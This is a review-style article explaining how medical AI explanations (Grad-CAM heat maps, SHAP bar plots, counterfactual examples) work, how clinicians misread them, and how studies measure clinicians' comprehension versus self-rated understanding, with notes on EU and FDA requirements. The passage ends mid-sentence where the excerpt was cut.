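# Do clinicians understand AI explanations? Measuring comprehension of heat maps, feature-contribution bar plots and counterfactual examples

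## What heat maps, bar plots and counterfactual examples show

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a family of methods that show people what an AI system's output depended on. In medicine, the output is usually a label for a scan or a risk score for a patient, and the explanation is usually a picture next to it. Three kinds are common. A heat map colours the regions of a scan that most influenced the output. A bar plot has one bar for each patient feature, such as age or blood pressure, and the bar's length shows how much that feature raised or lowered the score. A counterfactual example is an altered version of the patient's data or image for which the system would give a different output. These displays are intended for clinicians, and researchers have tried to find out whether clinicians understand them, some by asking for ratings and others by asking questions that have a right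 answer. Any such test relies on an account of what the displays mean, which is less obvious than it seems.

Some models need no separate explanation. If a paper scorecard gives two points for smoking and three for being over 65, a doctor can understand the score by redoing the sum. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the idea that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex model needs a second, simpler model that approximates it. Even a small model can be complex in this sense. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a toy network to predict law students' grades, and its two layers of 20 artificial neurons gave it 941 weights. The hospital model that Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) set out to explain in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning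 Models to Clinicians* is far bigger. It uses 55 features, recorded repeatedly during the stay, to estimate whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours.

Nobody can follow such a calculation by reading the weights, and the result alone gives a doctor little information. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, compare such a result to a pathology report that reads only "Malignant, confidence: 94%". They prefer models whose workings people can understand, where these perform as well. But most AI models in radiology are black boxes, so a separate procedure generates the explanation after the prediction.

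### Heat maps

Grad-CAM is one of the most common ways to make a heat map in radiology. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) for convolutional networks, a standard type of image-reading network. These networks pass a scan through a series of layers, each of which produces a stack of feature maps. A feature map is a small grid of numbers, in which a high number means that a certain pattern is present at that place in the scan. The patterns become more complex from layer to layer. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer because its patterns are the most complex and its feature maps still show where each pattern is, which later layers do not.

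Suppose the network has given a chest X-ray a high score for pneumonia. Call that score $y^c$, where $c$ stands for the class, and call the feature maps $A^1$, $A^2$ and so on. For every cell of every map the software computes a gradient, $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$: the rate at which the pneumonia score would rise if the number in row $i$, column $j$ of map $k$ went up slightly. It then averages the gradients over all $Z$ cells of a map, which leaves one weight for the whole map:

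$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A large positive weight means that the map's pattern counts towards pneumonia, and a negative weight means that it counts against. In the last step the software multiplies each map by its weight, adds up the results cell by cell, and drops whatever comes out negative:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

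ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.3, a cell with map values of 4 and 1 comes to 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7 and gets a colour. A cell with values of 1 and 5 comes to 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0, which ReLU sets to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they probably belong to other classes, and without that step their maps located the target object less well.

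The heat map is coarse. In the older networks studied, it starts as a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretches to the size of the image. On a chest X-ray 42 cm wide, each cell would be 3 cm wide, and the smooth outline of the coloured patch comes from the stretching. Each map also applies to only one class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the same network produces one map over the cat and another over the dog. An X-ray likewise has separate maps for pneumonia and for fluid around the lung.

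The colours in a heat map show a location and little else. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that their map finds the cat but leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat"; they had to combine it with a finer method to show the stripes. A red patch over the lower lung could mean that the network responded to hazy lung tissue, the edge of the diaphragm or a wire lying on the skin. Nor can a doctor tell from the patch whether a denser shadow there would raise or lower the score. The map also omits evidence against pneumonia, so a region that lowered the score looks the same as one that had no effect. The colour code varies too. Among the sample images in *Grad-CAM*, red marks evidence for the class in some maps, while blue marks it in maps from an older method that covers patches of the image and records how far the score falls.

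A red patch over the left lung means that the pneumonia score drew mostly on patterns in roughly that area. A common misreading is that the system found the disease there and recognised it. Durak and colleagues call trust in a convincing heat map perhaps the most important misconception in clinical XAI. One of their examples is a kind of network that detects pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. The drain and the air lie on the same side of the chest, so a coarse patch could easily cover both, and the radiologist couldn't tell which one the network had used. Later studies of chest X-rays and brain scans found that heat maps can also miss the right region altogether.

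### Bar plots

When the input is a patient's record, the usual display is a bar plot, and SHAP is a very common way to compute the bars. SHAP adapts a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the patient's features, and the payoff is the difference between the patient's predicted risk and a baseline risk. The baseline is the model's output for a reference patient or its average output over many patients.

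In an invented example, a model for cancer of the gullet gives a baseline risk of 2% to someone who does not smoke and swallows normally. Smoking alone raises the risk to 6%, difficulty swallowing alone raises it to 10%, and both together raise it to 30%. For a patient with both, the 28 percentage points above baseline have to be divided between the two features. This is hard because smoking adds 4 points for a person who swallows normally and 20 points for a person who does not. SHAP adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each feature's contribution across those orders.

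| Order | Smoking adds | Difficulty swallowing adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking first | 4 (from 2% to 6%) | 24 (from 6% to 30%) | 28 |
| Difficulty swallowing first | 20 (from 10% to 30%) | 8 (from 2% to 10%) | 28 |
| Average, which gives the bar | 12 | 16 | 28 |

For any number of features the rule is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ f(B_\pi \text{ with } i) - f(B_\pi) \right]$$

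Here $n$ is the number of features, and the sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\pi$ in which the software can add them. $B_\pi$ is the group of features that come before feature $i$ in a given order, and $f(B_\pi)$ is the model's output given only that group. The term in square brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the group. With two features there are two orders, so the value for smoking is ½ × 4 + ½ × 20 = 12. Ten features have 3,628,800 possible orders, so for models with many features the software usually estimates the values from a sample.

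Lundberg and Lee chose this rule because it is the only one of its kind with three properties. The bars plus the baseline add up exactly to the prediction (2 + 12 + 16 = 30). A missing feature gets no bar. And if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same, whichever other features are present, its bar does not shrink. A simpler method, which removes one feature at a time and records the drop, gives bars of 20 and 24 in the example. These total 44, but the prediction is only 28 points above the baseline.

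The smoking bar means that smoking accounts for 12 of the 28 points by which this model's output exceeds the baseline patient's, averaged over all orders of adding the features. Without smoking, the model would give 10%, not the 18% a reader might get by subtracting 12 points. No single comparison in the example shows a change of 12 points.

The plot also doesn't show a doctor whether the shortcut works. Suppose a second model gives 14% for smoking alone, 18% for difficulty swallowing alone, and again 2% at baseline and 30% for both. Its bars are also 12 and 16, but in this model smoking adds 12 points whether it is added first or second, so removing it does lower the output by 12. A model is called "additive" if each feature contributes its own amount regardless of the others. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues,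 2026) shows how a doctor could misread SHAP values when a model isn't additive. In its hypothetical example, a doctor uses a heart-disease model for a 43-year-old patient. The SHAP value for age is −0.22 for this patient and about zero for a patient of 53, so the doctor infers that the patient would have a higher predicted risk ten years on. But in one case, raising the age and holding everything else fixed lowered the predicted risk. Changing the age can also change what other features contribute, such as chest pain during exercise, and the plot for age doesn't show this. The paper proposes printing, beside the SHAP values, how much the output actually changes among similar patients when age varies.

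The bars also depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, lists several common baselines, including a record of zeros, the population average and a sample of real patients. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) used a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker of the patient's sex. If the baseline in the invented example were a smoker, the smoking bar would vanish and difficulty swallowing would get 24 points, for the same patient and model. A bar pointing down therefore means "lower than the reference", which need not mean low. In a worked case in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, the patient's type of chest pain contributes −0.15 because the patient is compared with the average patient in the data.

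### Counterfactual examples

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the system gave score $p$ because certain variables had certain values, and would have given score $p'$ if those variables had taken other values and the rest had stayed the same. Ideally, the change in values is as small as possible.

Applying this to the patient with the 30% risk requires a decision as the output, so suppose the system recommends referral to a specialist at a risk of 8% or more. Without the swallowing difficulty, the predicted risk falls to 6% and the system no longer recommends referral, but without the smoking it falls only to 10% and the recommendation stands. Removing both would lower the risk to 2% and also reverse the recommendation, but this changes more than necessary. The counterfactual example is therefore the same smoker with normal swallowing. In the second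 model, which has identical bars, neither change alone would be enough, since the resulting risks of 14% and 18% are both above the threshold.

Real records have numbers that can take many values, and there the software has to search. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered record $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \left( f(x') - y' \right)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises a model output far from the target $y'$, and the second penalises distance from the original record $x$. The search raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target. For $d$, they add up the absolute changes, each divided by how widely that feature varies in the data, which favours solutions that change only a few features. They tried this on a model of diabetes risk with a target score of 0.5. For one woman, the counterfactual was a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3,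 which would give a score of 0.51. For another, both blood glucose and insulin had to change. Brown and colleagues use a different search for their ward patients. It replaces as few features as it can with whole series of measurements from other patients, such as a lower heart rate and a higher blood pressure, until the risk falls below the 95th percentile.

From the invented example, a clinician can correctly conclude that this model would not have recommended referral if swallowing had been normal and everything else the same. A clinician might also wrongly conclude that smoking did not matter because the example leaves it unchanged, when smoking adds 20 points to this patient's score. Wachter and colleagues warn that an unchanged feature is not evidence of irrelevance, since a counterfactual describes only some of the things a decision depends on. Which ones it includes depends on the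 threshold. Removing either feature would cancel the referral at a threshold of 12%, but both would have to be removed at 3%, the threshold in the English guidelines for suspected cancer. Günther and colleagues add that people tend to expect a counterfactual to hold if the change goes further in the same direction, or if another feature shifts a little in the meantime, but neither is guaranteed with a complex model.

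The plain search fails on images because a minute change to many pixels can flip a network's output while the picture looks the same to the eye. Wachter and colleagues suggest that this happens because the altered image lies slightly outside the range of real ones. Cruder methods replace part of the image with other values, which *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) criticises as often irregular and meaningless. Most researchers therefore use a generative model, a network that has learned from many real scans to produce new ones. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network makes images while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and training them against each other improves both. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image step by step. To make a counterfactual, the software uses the classifier's output to steer the edits towards the other label,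 and the generative model keeps the result looking like a scan. *CPathOGen* (2026) describes MoPaDi, a system of this kind for microscope slides, which reshapes the tissue in the image towards a target prediction. If a classifier has called a mammogram high-risk, the counterfactual might show the same breast with a smaller or smoother lesion.

A doctor may conclude from such a picture that this classifier would call the altered mammogram low-risk. It is harder to know whether the smoother edge was the deciding factor. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that such pictures use one black box to explain another. The smooth edge may reflect the classifier's criterion or what the generative model has learned about how low-risk breasts look. Their method uses no generative model. For a scan that the classifier has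 called healthy, it finds the most similar scan labelled diseased and extracts a minimal set of pixels that was enough for that label. It then shifts the pixels in a small area of the healthy-labelled scan towards those values, a step at a time, until the label flips. They tried it on 560 brain images and 277 photographs of skin lesions, and the altered images stayed closer to the originals than those from generative models. The altered patch need not resemble a tumour. They accept this because a classifier that labels a meaningless smudge as a tumour has a fault that the method should expose.

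### Model-based and causal readings

In the invented example, difficulty swallowing has the longer bar, and removing it from the record cancels the referral. The tumour causes this symptom by narrowing the gullet, rather than the reverse. If a surgeon widened the gullet with a stent, the patient could swallow again and the record would change to "no difficulty swallowing". The model's output would then drop to 6% with the tumour still in place. The model-based reading, "The model gives a higher risk when the record contains this symptom", is correct. Neither the bar plot nor the counterfactual supports the causal reading, "This symptom raises the patient's risk". Smoking does cause this cancer, but the model only compares smokers with non-smokers and does not estimate how quitting today would change a patient's risk.

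Papers that apply these methods to patients now often warn readers about interpreting the results. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, which predicts live births after fertility treatment, cautions that a high SHAP value for embryo quality is not evidence that changing embryo quality would change the chance of a birth. A feature may also have a high value because it is a proxy for something that wasn't measured. The sign of a value can mislead too. In a constructed diabetes example in *cc-Shapley* (2026), one variable is only a suppressor, meaning that it improves prediction by correcting for noise in another variable, but its negative Shapley values make high levels of it look protective against the disease.

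Counterfactual examples carry the same risk, perhaps a greater one, because "if your insulin were lower" sounds like advice. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out causal models and treat the features as independent, so their search may change a woman's number of pregnancies without changing her age. They acknowledge that doctors who want to know which treatment would move a patient out of a risk group might need counterfactuals from an accurate causal model. The model-based reading is still useful to a doctor deciding whether to trust a particular output, the case Günther and colleagues imagine, because it shows what the output depended on.

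### Faithful and plausible explanations

All the readings so far are based on the assumption that the display represents the model correctly. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that people easily confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces the person looking at it.

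An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and vice versa. If a network detects pneumothorax from the chest drain and the heat map highlights the drain, the map is faithful but a radiologist will find it implausible. Such a map is useful because it exposes the network's fault. Durak and colleagues worry more about a map that covers the lesion but reflects little of what the network computed, because it looks exactly like a faithful one. They cite an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, a few layers at a time, and found that several popular methods still produced similar heat maps. Those maps evidently followed the image's edges and textures, which don't depend on what the network has learned.

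Different methods also disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey report a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features identically. A clinician who sees two conflicting maps will be inclined to keep the one that fits the clinical picture, which favors plausible explanations. Faithfulness is tested without the clinician, for example by erasing the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. Such tests used to be rare in radiology. According to a review that Durak and colleagues cite, only one of 179 deep-learning studies from 2016 to early 2021 that included an explanation used a formal measure of its quality.

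Perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Better performance with an explanation does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text, but picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though no highlight has anything to do with how the system reached its answer.

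## How understanding is measured

A clinician can find the longest bar in a plot but misunderstand what its length represents, so whether they count as understanding the plot depends on what researchers ask. Four abilities are worth testing, from least to most demanding: reading the display, knowing what its quantities mean, predicting the model's output, and noticing when the model is wrong. Researchers can set questions and tasks that have right answers (measured comprehension) or ask clinicians how well they think they understand (felt understanding). Most studies ask clinicians to rate their own understanding, which is quicker.

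### Questions with a right answer

The examples below use the invented patient from the previous section, whose predicted cancer risk is 30%, with bars of 12 points for smoking and 16 for difficulty swallowing.

To test whether clinicians can read a bar plot, a researcher might ask which feature raised the score most, but they can answer just by comparing the lengths of the bars. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) collected the wording of questions from 82 user studies. One study asked medical experts to name the three factors that most influenced a cancer diagnosis. Most could identify the important features, and they found the charts easy to interpret, but their main comment was that the methods did not explain the diagnosis. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues conclude that understanding an explanation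 is not a proxy for understanding the model.

A multiple-choice test suits the meaning of the quantities. For the smoking bar, the question could be what a length of 12 points means, with these options:

- A. If the patient stops smoking, the risk of cancer falls by 12 percentage points.
- B. With smoking removed from the record, the model would give 18%.
- C. Smoking accounts for 12 of the 28 points between the baseline and this prediction, averaged over all orders of adding the features.
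- D. Of all smokers with this symptom, 12% have the cancer.

C is correct. A is the causal reading and B is the subtraction error, so the researcher can tell from a wrong answer which mistake the clinician made. But C is also the longest and most technical option, and anyone used to exams will suspect it is the correct answer for that reason alone. Recognizing a correct definition is also easier than producing one, and at least one published test of bar plots asked people only to recognize it. The test writer also has to word the correct option accurately, which takes some care with SHAP values.

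In a prediction task, people who have seen explanations must say what the AI will output for a case. Suppose the system recommends referral at a risk of 12% or more, and clinicians are asked whether it would still refer this patient if the patient did not smoke. The correct answer is no, because the model gives a risk of 10% for difficulty swallowing alone. A clinician who subtracts the smoking bar from 30% gets 18% and says yes. If the threshold were 8%, yes would be the correct answer, and the clinician would be marked correct despite misreading the plot. Whether the task detects a misreading therefore depends on the cases chosen.

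But nobody could work out that 10% from the bar plot, because the additive model in the previous section had the same two bars and would give 18%. A clinician who reads the display correctly may therefore still make a wrong prediction because the display leaves out necessary information. A clinician may also predict correctly without using the display, since a doctor who assumes that the AI mostly agrees with good doctors can guess much of its output from medical knowledge. Researchers can check for this by including a comparison group that sees no explanations and cases in which the AI's output contradicts medical knowledge.

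To test whether clinicians notice errors, researchers mix deliberately wrong AI output with correct output and ask for a decision on each case. For example, the AI might report a pneumothorax on a normal chest X-ray, with a red patch over the supposed spot, and the radiologist has to accept or reject the finding. In a study of rehabilitation assessment that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues include, the researchers counted how often participants accepted and rejected correct outputs, and did the same for wrong ones. Accepting wrong outputs is over-reliance, but that count is hard to interpret without the others, because a clinician who rejects everything would catch every error while also rejecting all the correct outputs.

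Clinicians can do well on this task without understanding the explanation. An experienced radiologist will reject a false pneumothorax because the lung looks normal, even without seeing the heat map. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong, which would let people spot errors very well without knowing how it works. A clinician can thus succeed at a demanding task without the simpler abilities. To isolate what the explanation adds, researchers need a condition in which clinicians see the same AI output without it. The proportion of errors also matters, because if half the outputs are wrong, participants may notice and become more suspicious than they would be on a ward.

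These scores don't show how a person arrived at an answer. In a think-aloud interview, clinicians work through a case while saying what they are looking at and how they interpret it, so the interviewer can hear a misreading as it happens. A typical prompt would be "Tell me what this bar means to you". *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 hospital studies, all of which used interviews or focus groups and two of which used think-aloud sessions. Clinicians found SHAP plots difficult to interpret and wanted simple plots they could read quickly. A participant in a paediatric intensive care study spoke of the "mental gymnastics" a display would require at three in the morning.

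Such remarks are useful to designers, but someone who says a plot is hard to read is still reporting a feeling. Several of the studies also had ten participants or fewer, and Van Dort and colleagues found that five of the 16 studies did not describe their analysis in enough detail to judge the findings easily. Interviews can show that a misreading exists, but they provide little evidence of how common it is.

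### Rating scales

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), is one standard way to measure whether users feel they understand a system. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel this, and they designed the scale to measure that feeling. Users rate how far they agree with statements such as "This explanation of how the software works has sufficient detail". *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used the scale with eight statements and five possible answers, from "completely agree" to "completely disagree".

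Hoffman and colleagues began with nine statements and asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers how essential each one was. Many found the statement about irrelevant details confusing, so the team dropped it. Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology, such as how cruise control works. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but, with only eight raters, not statistically significant by the usual standard.

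So the scale can probably distinguish a decent explanation from a poor one, but neither check tested what the raters had understood. Hoffman and colleagues separate satisfaction from the user's mental model, meaning the user's understanding of the AI system. They hypothesize that satisfying explanations lead to a good mental model.

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019) proposed the System Causability Scale, with medicine in mind, in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*. Users rate ten statements, such as "I did not need support to understand the explanations", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the total divided by 50. In a demonstration, a doctor rated the Framingham tool, a long-established calculator of heart disease risk. The ratings totalled 43, for a score of 0.86. A doctor who strongly disagreed with every statement would still give the tool 0.20,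 the lowest possible score, and one who was neutral throughout would give it 0.60. A score of 0.86 therefore should not be read as 86%.

The scale's choice of statements is a bigger problem for measuring understanding than its arithmetic. One statement is about whether the explanations were timely, and another is about changing the level of detail. Statement 8 is a guess that most other people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) adapts the scale into Italian and drops statement 8 because it did badly in expert review.

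Statement 5 is that the explanations "helped me to understand causality". A clinician who strongly agrees with this after seeing a SHAP bar plot may well have mistaken feature contributions for causes, and that mistake raises the score. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) traces such limits to the older usability questionnaire on which the scale was based, which its inventor meant to be "quick and dirty". According to the paper, both were designed with brevity ahead of validity.

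Many researchers write their own statements instead. Some of the statements that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues collected come close to each of the four abilities. A side-by-side comparison shows most clearly how these statements differ from a test.

| Ability | Statement to rate, from the review | Test of the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the display | "The barplot with feature contribution is easy to interpret" | Name the three features that counted most |
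| Knowing what the quantities mean | "The interpretations are clear, and I understand the reasoning" | Choose the right definition of a bar |
| Predicting the output | "I understand how the model would behave for another patient" | Say what the model will output for another patient |
| Noticing errors | "I understand when and why" the tool "may provide the wrong recommendation" | Accept or reject outputs, some of them wrong |

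If clinicians agree that they know how the model would behave for another patient, a researcher could check that claim in a few minutes by testing them on a handful of new patients.

### Why felt understanding can exceed comprehension

A good reason to check understanding is that people believe they can explain how things work in more depth than they can. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this effect in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the effect, describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They then answered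 a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

In several versions of an experiment, Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of a topic lower after having to explain it. People overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). This matters for AI explanations because the way a model reaches an output is a mechanism.

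*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists four causes that psychologists have proposed for why people overestimate how well they understand the way something works. People remember having seen how it works and overrate how much of it they could reconstruct. They mistake being able to name the parts for knowing how the parts interact. They have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would include, whereas with a simple fact, such as a country's capital, they can tell whether they have given the right answer. They also rarely have to explain complicated things, so they seldom find out that they can't.

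Bar plots seem especially likely to make readers confuse knowing what a feature's name means with knowing how the model uses it. A doctor knows what "difficulty swallowing" is and sees a number beside it, but the plot doesn't show that smoking adds far more to the predicted risk when the patient also has difficulty swallowing. Clinicians could be more prone to this confusion than laypeople, because medical training makes the labels more familiar but doesn't teach how the model combines the features. This is a conjecture, and clinicians' habit of questioning test results might protect them.

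The phrase "how it works" is also ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker. The person wants to know which button to press and isn't interested in radio waves. People may also mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing what goes on inside it. A nurse who agrees with "I understand how the system works" may reasonably mean that a red score calls for a visit to the bedside, even if the item was meant to measure whether the nurse knows how the system produces the score.

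Chromik and colleagues tested for the illusion with SHAP. Their participants, who had no technical background, played private lenders on an invented lending website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI prediction of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Each cell was shaded according to its feature's SHAP value. The predictions came from a working model of 100 decision trees, which used seven features, such as whether the applicant had a negative entry on their credit report. The participants had to work out from these 16 cases how the model behaved in general. The researchers watched 40 people do this and then ran the study with 107 online workers.

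Chromik and colleagues hypothesized that the explanations would raise people's ratings of their own understanding, and that the ratings would fall once someone examined that understanding. The ratings did fall, and the researchers conclude that non-technical users are subject to the illusion when they rely on SHAP explanations. They point out that SHAP values hide interactions between features behind simple numbers, so a user who has seen what a feature did in a few cases may think it does the same in all of them.

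The participants were judging loans, so the result applies to clinicians only by analogy. A drop in self-rated understanding also shows only that people came to think they had overrated themselves. A hard enough exam could lower the confidence of someone who had understood the table well, so researchers also need test scores to know how much participants understood.

### Scores, ratings and how to compare them

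Raw test scores flatter people because guessing earns marks. With four options, someone who knows nothing will be right 25% of the time on average. If clinicians get 40% right, they are 15 points above chance, out of the 75 points between chance and a perfect score:

$$\frac{p - c}{1 - c} = \frac{0.40 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = 0.20$$

Here $p$ is the proportion of correct answers and $c$ is the proportion expected from guessing. The clinicians' score is a fifth of the way from chance to perfect. On a two-option test, where chance is 50%, they would need 60% for the same result, and 40% would be below chance.

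One way to picture the 0.20 is that, of 100 clinicians, 20 know the answer and 80 guess. A quarter of the guessers are right, which brings the number of correct answers to 40. But people who don't know the answer seldom guess blindly. Some can rule out two of the options and guess between the rest, which inflates the score. Others hold a wrong belief. If 70 of the 100 are convinced that the smoking bar can be subtracted, they will choose option B, and the share of correct answers could be well below 25%. A score below chance usually points to a shared misreading, which teaching might correct.

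It is harder to distinguish a small group's score from guessing. If four out of ten clinicians answer a four-option question correctly, they score 40%, but ten people guessing at random would do at least as well 22% of the time. If 40 out of 100 clinicians answer correctly, the score is the same, but 100 people guessing would do at least as well less than 0.1% of the time.

Subtracting a clinician's test score from their rating of their own understanding does not give a meaningful measure of overconfidence. Suppose a clinician rates their understanding of a heat map at 8 out of 10 and answers 4 out of 10 questions about it correctly. If the questions had been easier, the same clinician might have answered 8 correctly, and the 4-point gap would have disappeared without any change in what the clinician felt or knew. There is also no agreed amount of understanding that deserves an 8, and a cautious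 colleague who understands just as much may choose a 6. Even the steps on a rating scale may differ in size. Holzinger and colleagues warn that, on their own scale, nobody can assume that moving from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" represents the same change in feeling as moving from "disagree" to "neutral".

Rankings avoid the problem because they use only the order. A researcher can ask whether the clinicians who rate their own understanding highest also have the highest test scores, or whether the display that clinicians rate as clearest is the one they answer most questions about correctly. If they rate the bar plot above the counterfactual example but score better with the counterfactual example, their ratings are a poor guide to choosing between the two. However, rankings can't show whether clinicians are overconfident in absolute terms, because all of them could greatly overestimate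 their understanding even if the order of their ratings matched the order of their scores.

To measure overconfidence, a researcher can ask people to forecast their own score. If a clinician answers ten questions and expects to have got eight right but got only four, the overestimate is four questions. The subtraction is legitimate because the forecast and the score are in the same unit. A harder or easier set of questions could give a different gap. With four options per question, a sensible person who knew nothing would forecast two or three right out of ten.

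Comparing people's forecasts of their own scores with their actual scores can exaggerate how overconfident the low scorers are. Some of them guessed unluckily and could not have foreseen it, so their forecasts will look too high. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that this effect, called regression to the mean, explains part of the well-known finding that people with little skill overrate themselves, though how much is disputed. A finding that the worst-scoring clinicians were the most overconfident should therefore be interpreted with care. One remedy is to identify the weak scorers with half of the questions and measure their overconfidence on the other half. The average gap between forecast and score for the whole group is less of a problem, since good and bad luck should roughly cancel out.

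### Current practice and legal requirements

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed 82 studies, covering papers up to May 2024, and found that 33 measured understanding. Of these, 17 relied only on users' own reports, which the reviewers call surprising because people tend to overestimate how well they understand. Only two studies used questionnaires to find out what users believed about the model. The reviewers also found that most researchers wrote their own questionnaires and almost never reused a question from an earlier study. If clinicians at one hospital rate their understanding 4 out of 5 on average and those at another rate theirs 3, the difference could therefore come from the displays, the clinicians or just the wording of the questions.

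In a newer review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. Most of these explanations were heat maps or similar displays. Researchers explicitly measured understandability in 33 of the studies, and the reviewers classed 25 of the results as positive, six as mixed and two as negative.

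Three quarters of the results for heat maps were positive, but these 25 results do not all show that clinicians understood the explanations. The researchers mostly measured understandability by having clinicians rate how clear an explanation was, and the reviewers group these ratings together with structured tasks. The reviewers also count the System Usability Scale, the "quick and dirty" questionnaire on which Holzinger's group modelled theirs, as a measure of understandability. Its ten statements are about matters such as whether a system is cumbersome to use, and none is about understanding what the system's output means.

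The results look different when researchers test whether clinicians notice errors. Ud Din and colleagues found only six studies that did so explicitly, for example by including deliberately misclassified cases. Two had positive results, two had negative results, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, including when it was wrong. Six studies are too few to say how explanations affect safety in general, but they give no reason to assume that an explanation clinicians call clear will help them catch a wrong output.

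Ud Din and colleagues write that self-reports systematically overestimate true comprehension and clinical benefit. They may be right, but the evidence they cite is thin. One study compared 27 ophthalmologists' ratings with their actual comprehension, and another used eye tracking. Most of the studies they reviewed could not test this claim because they collected only ratings and had nothing to compare them with.

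The other weakness is small samples. The median study had only 10 clinicians, so few that four right answers out of ten could easily be luck. The reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as having a high risk of bias. They report 31 studies at high risk, 13 at moderate and 8 at low. These ratings and their counts of study designs each add up to 52, although there are only 51 studies. They may have counted one study twice, but that would not change the overall pattern.

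The review's total of 861 clinicians is too high because it includes 118 participants from a single study who, as the reviewers say, were not experts. Without them the total is 743. The same study is also the review's strongest evidence that counterfactual examples work better than heat maps, so that conclusion rests largely on people who do not read scans professionally.

Regulators ask makers of medical AI to help users understand it, but only sometimes to test whether they do. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the danger of over-reliance. Neither article prescribes a comprehension test or a pass mark.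 An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued non-binding guidance on human factors in 2016. It recommends that makers watch at least 15 people from each user group carry out the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and question them on knowledge that observers cannot see in their behaviour. That is more people than the median imaging study had, but the guidance is about safe use of the whole device, so a maker might test a heat map only if misreading it could seriously harm a patient. FDA staff have also proposed a scorecard for explanations in *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a research paper by Lago,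 Zamzmi and colleagues that is not official policy. The scorecard would judge an explanation's usefulness by its effect on how well users do their task, alongside three criteria that software 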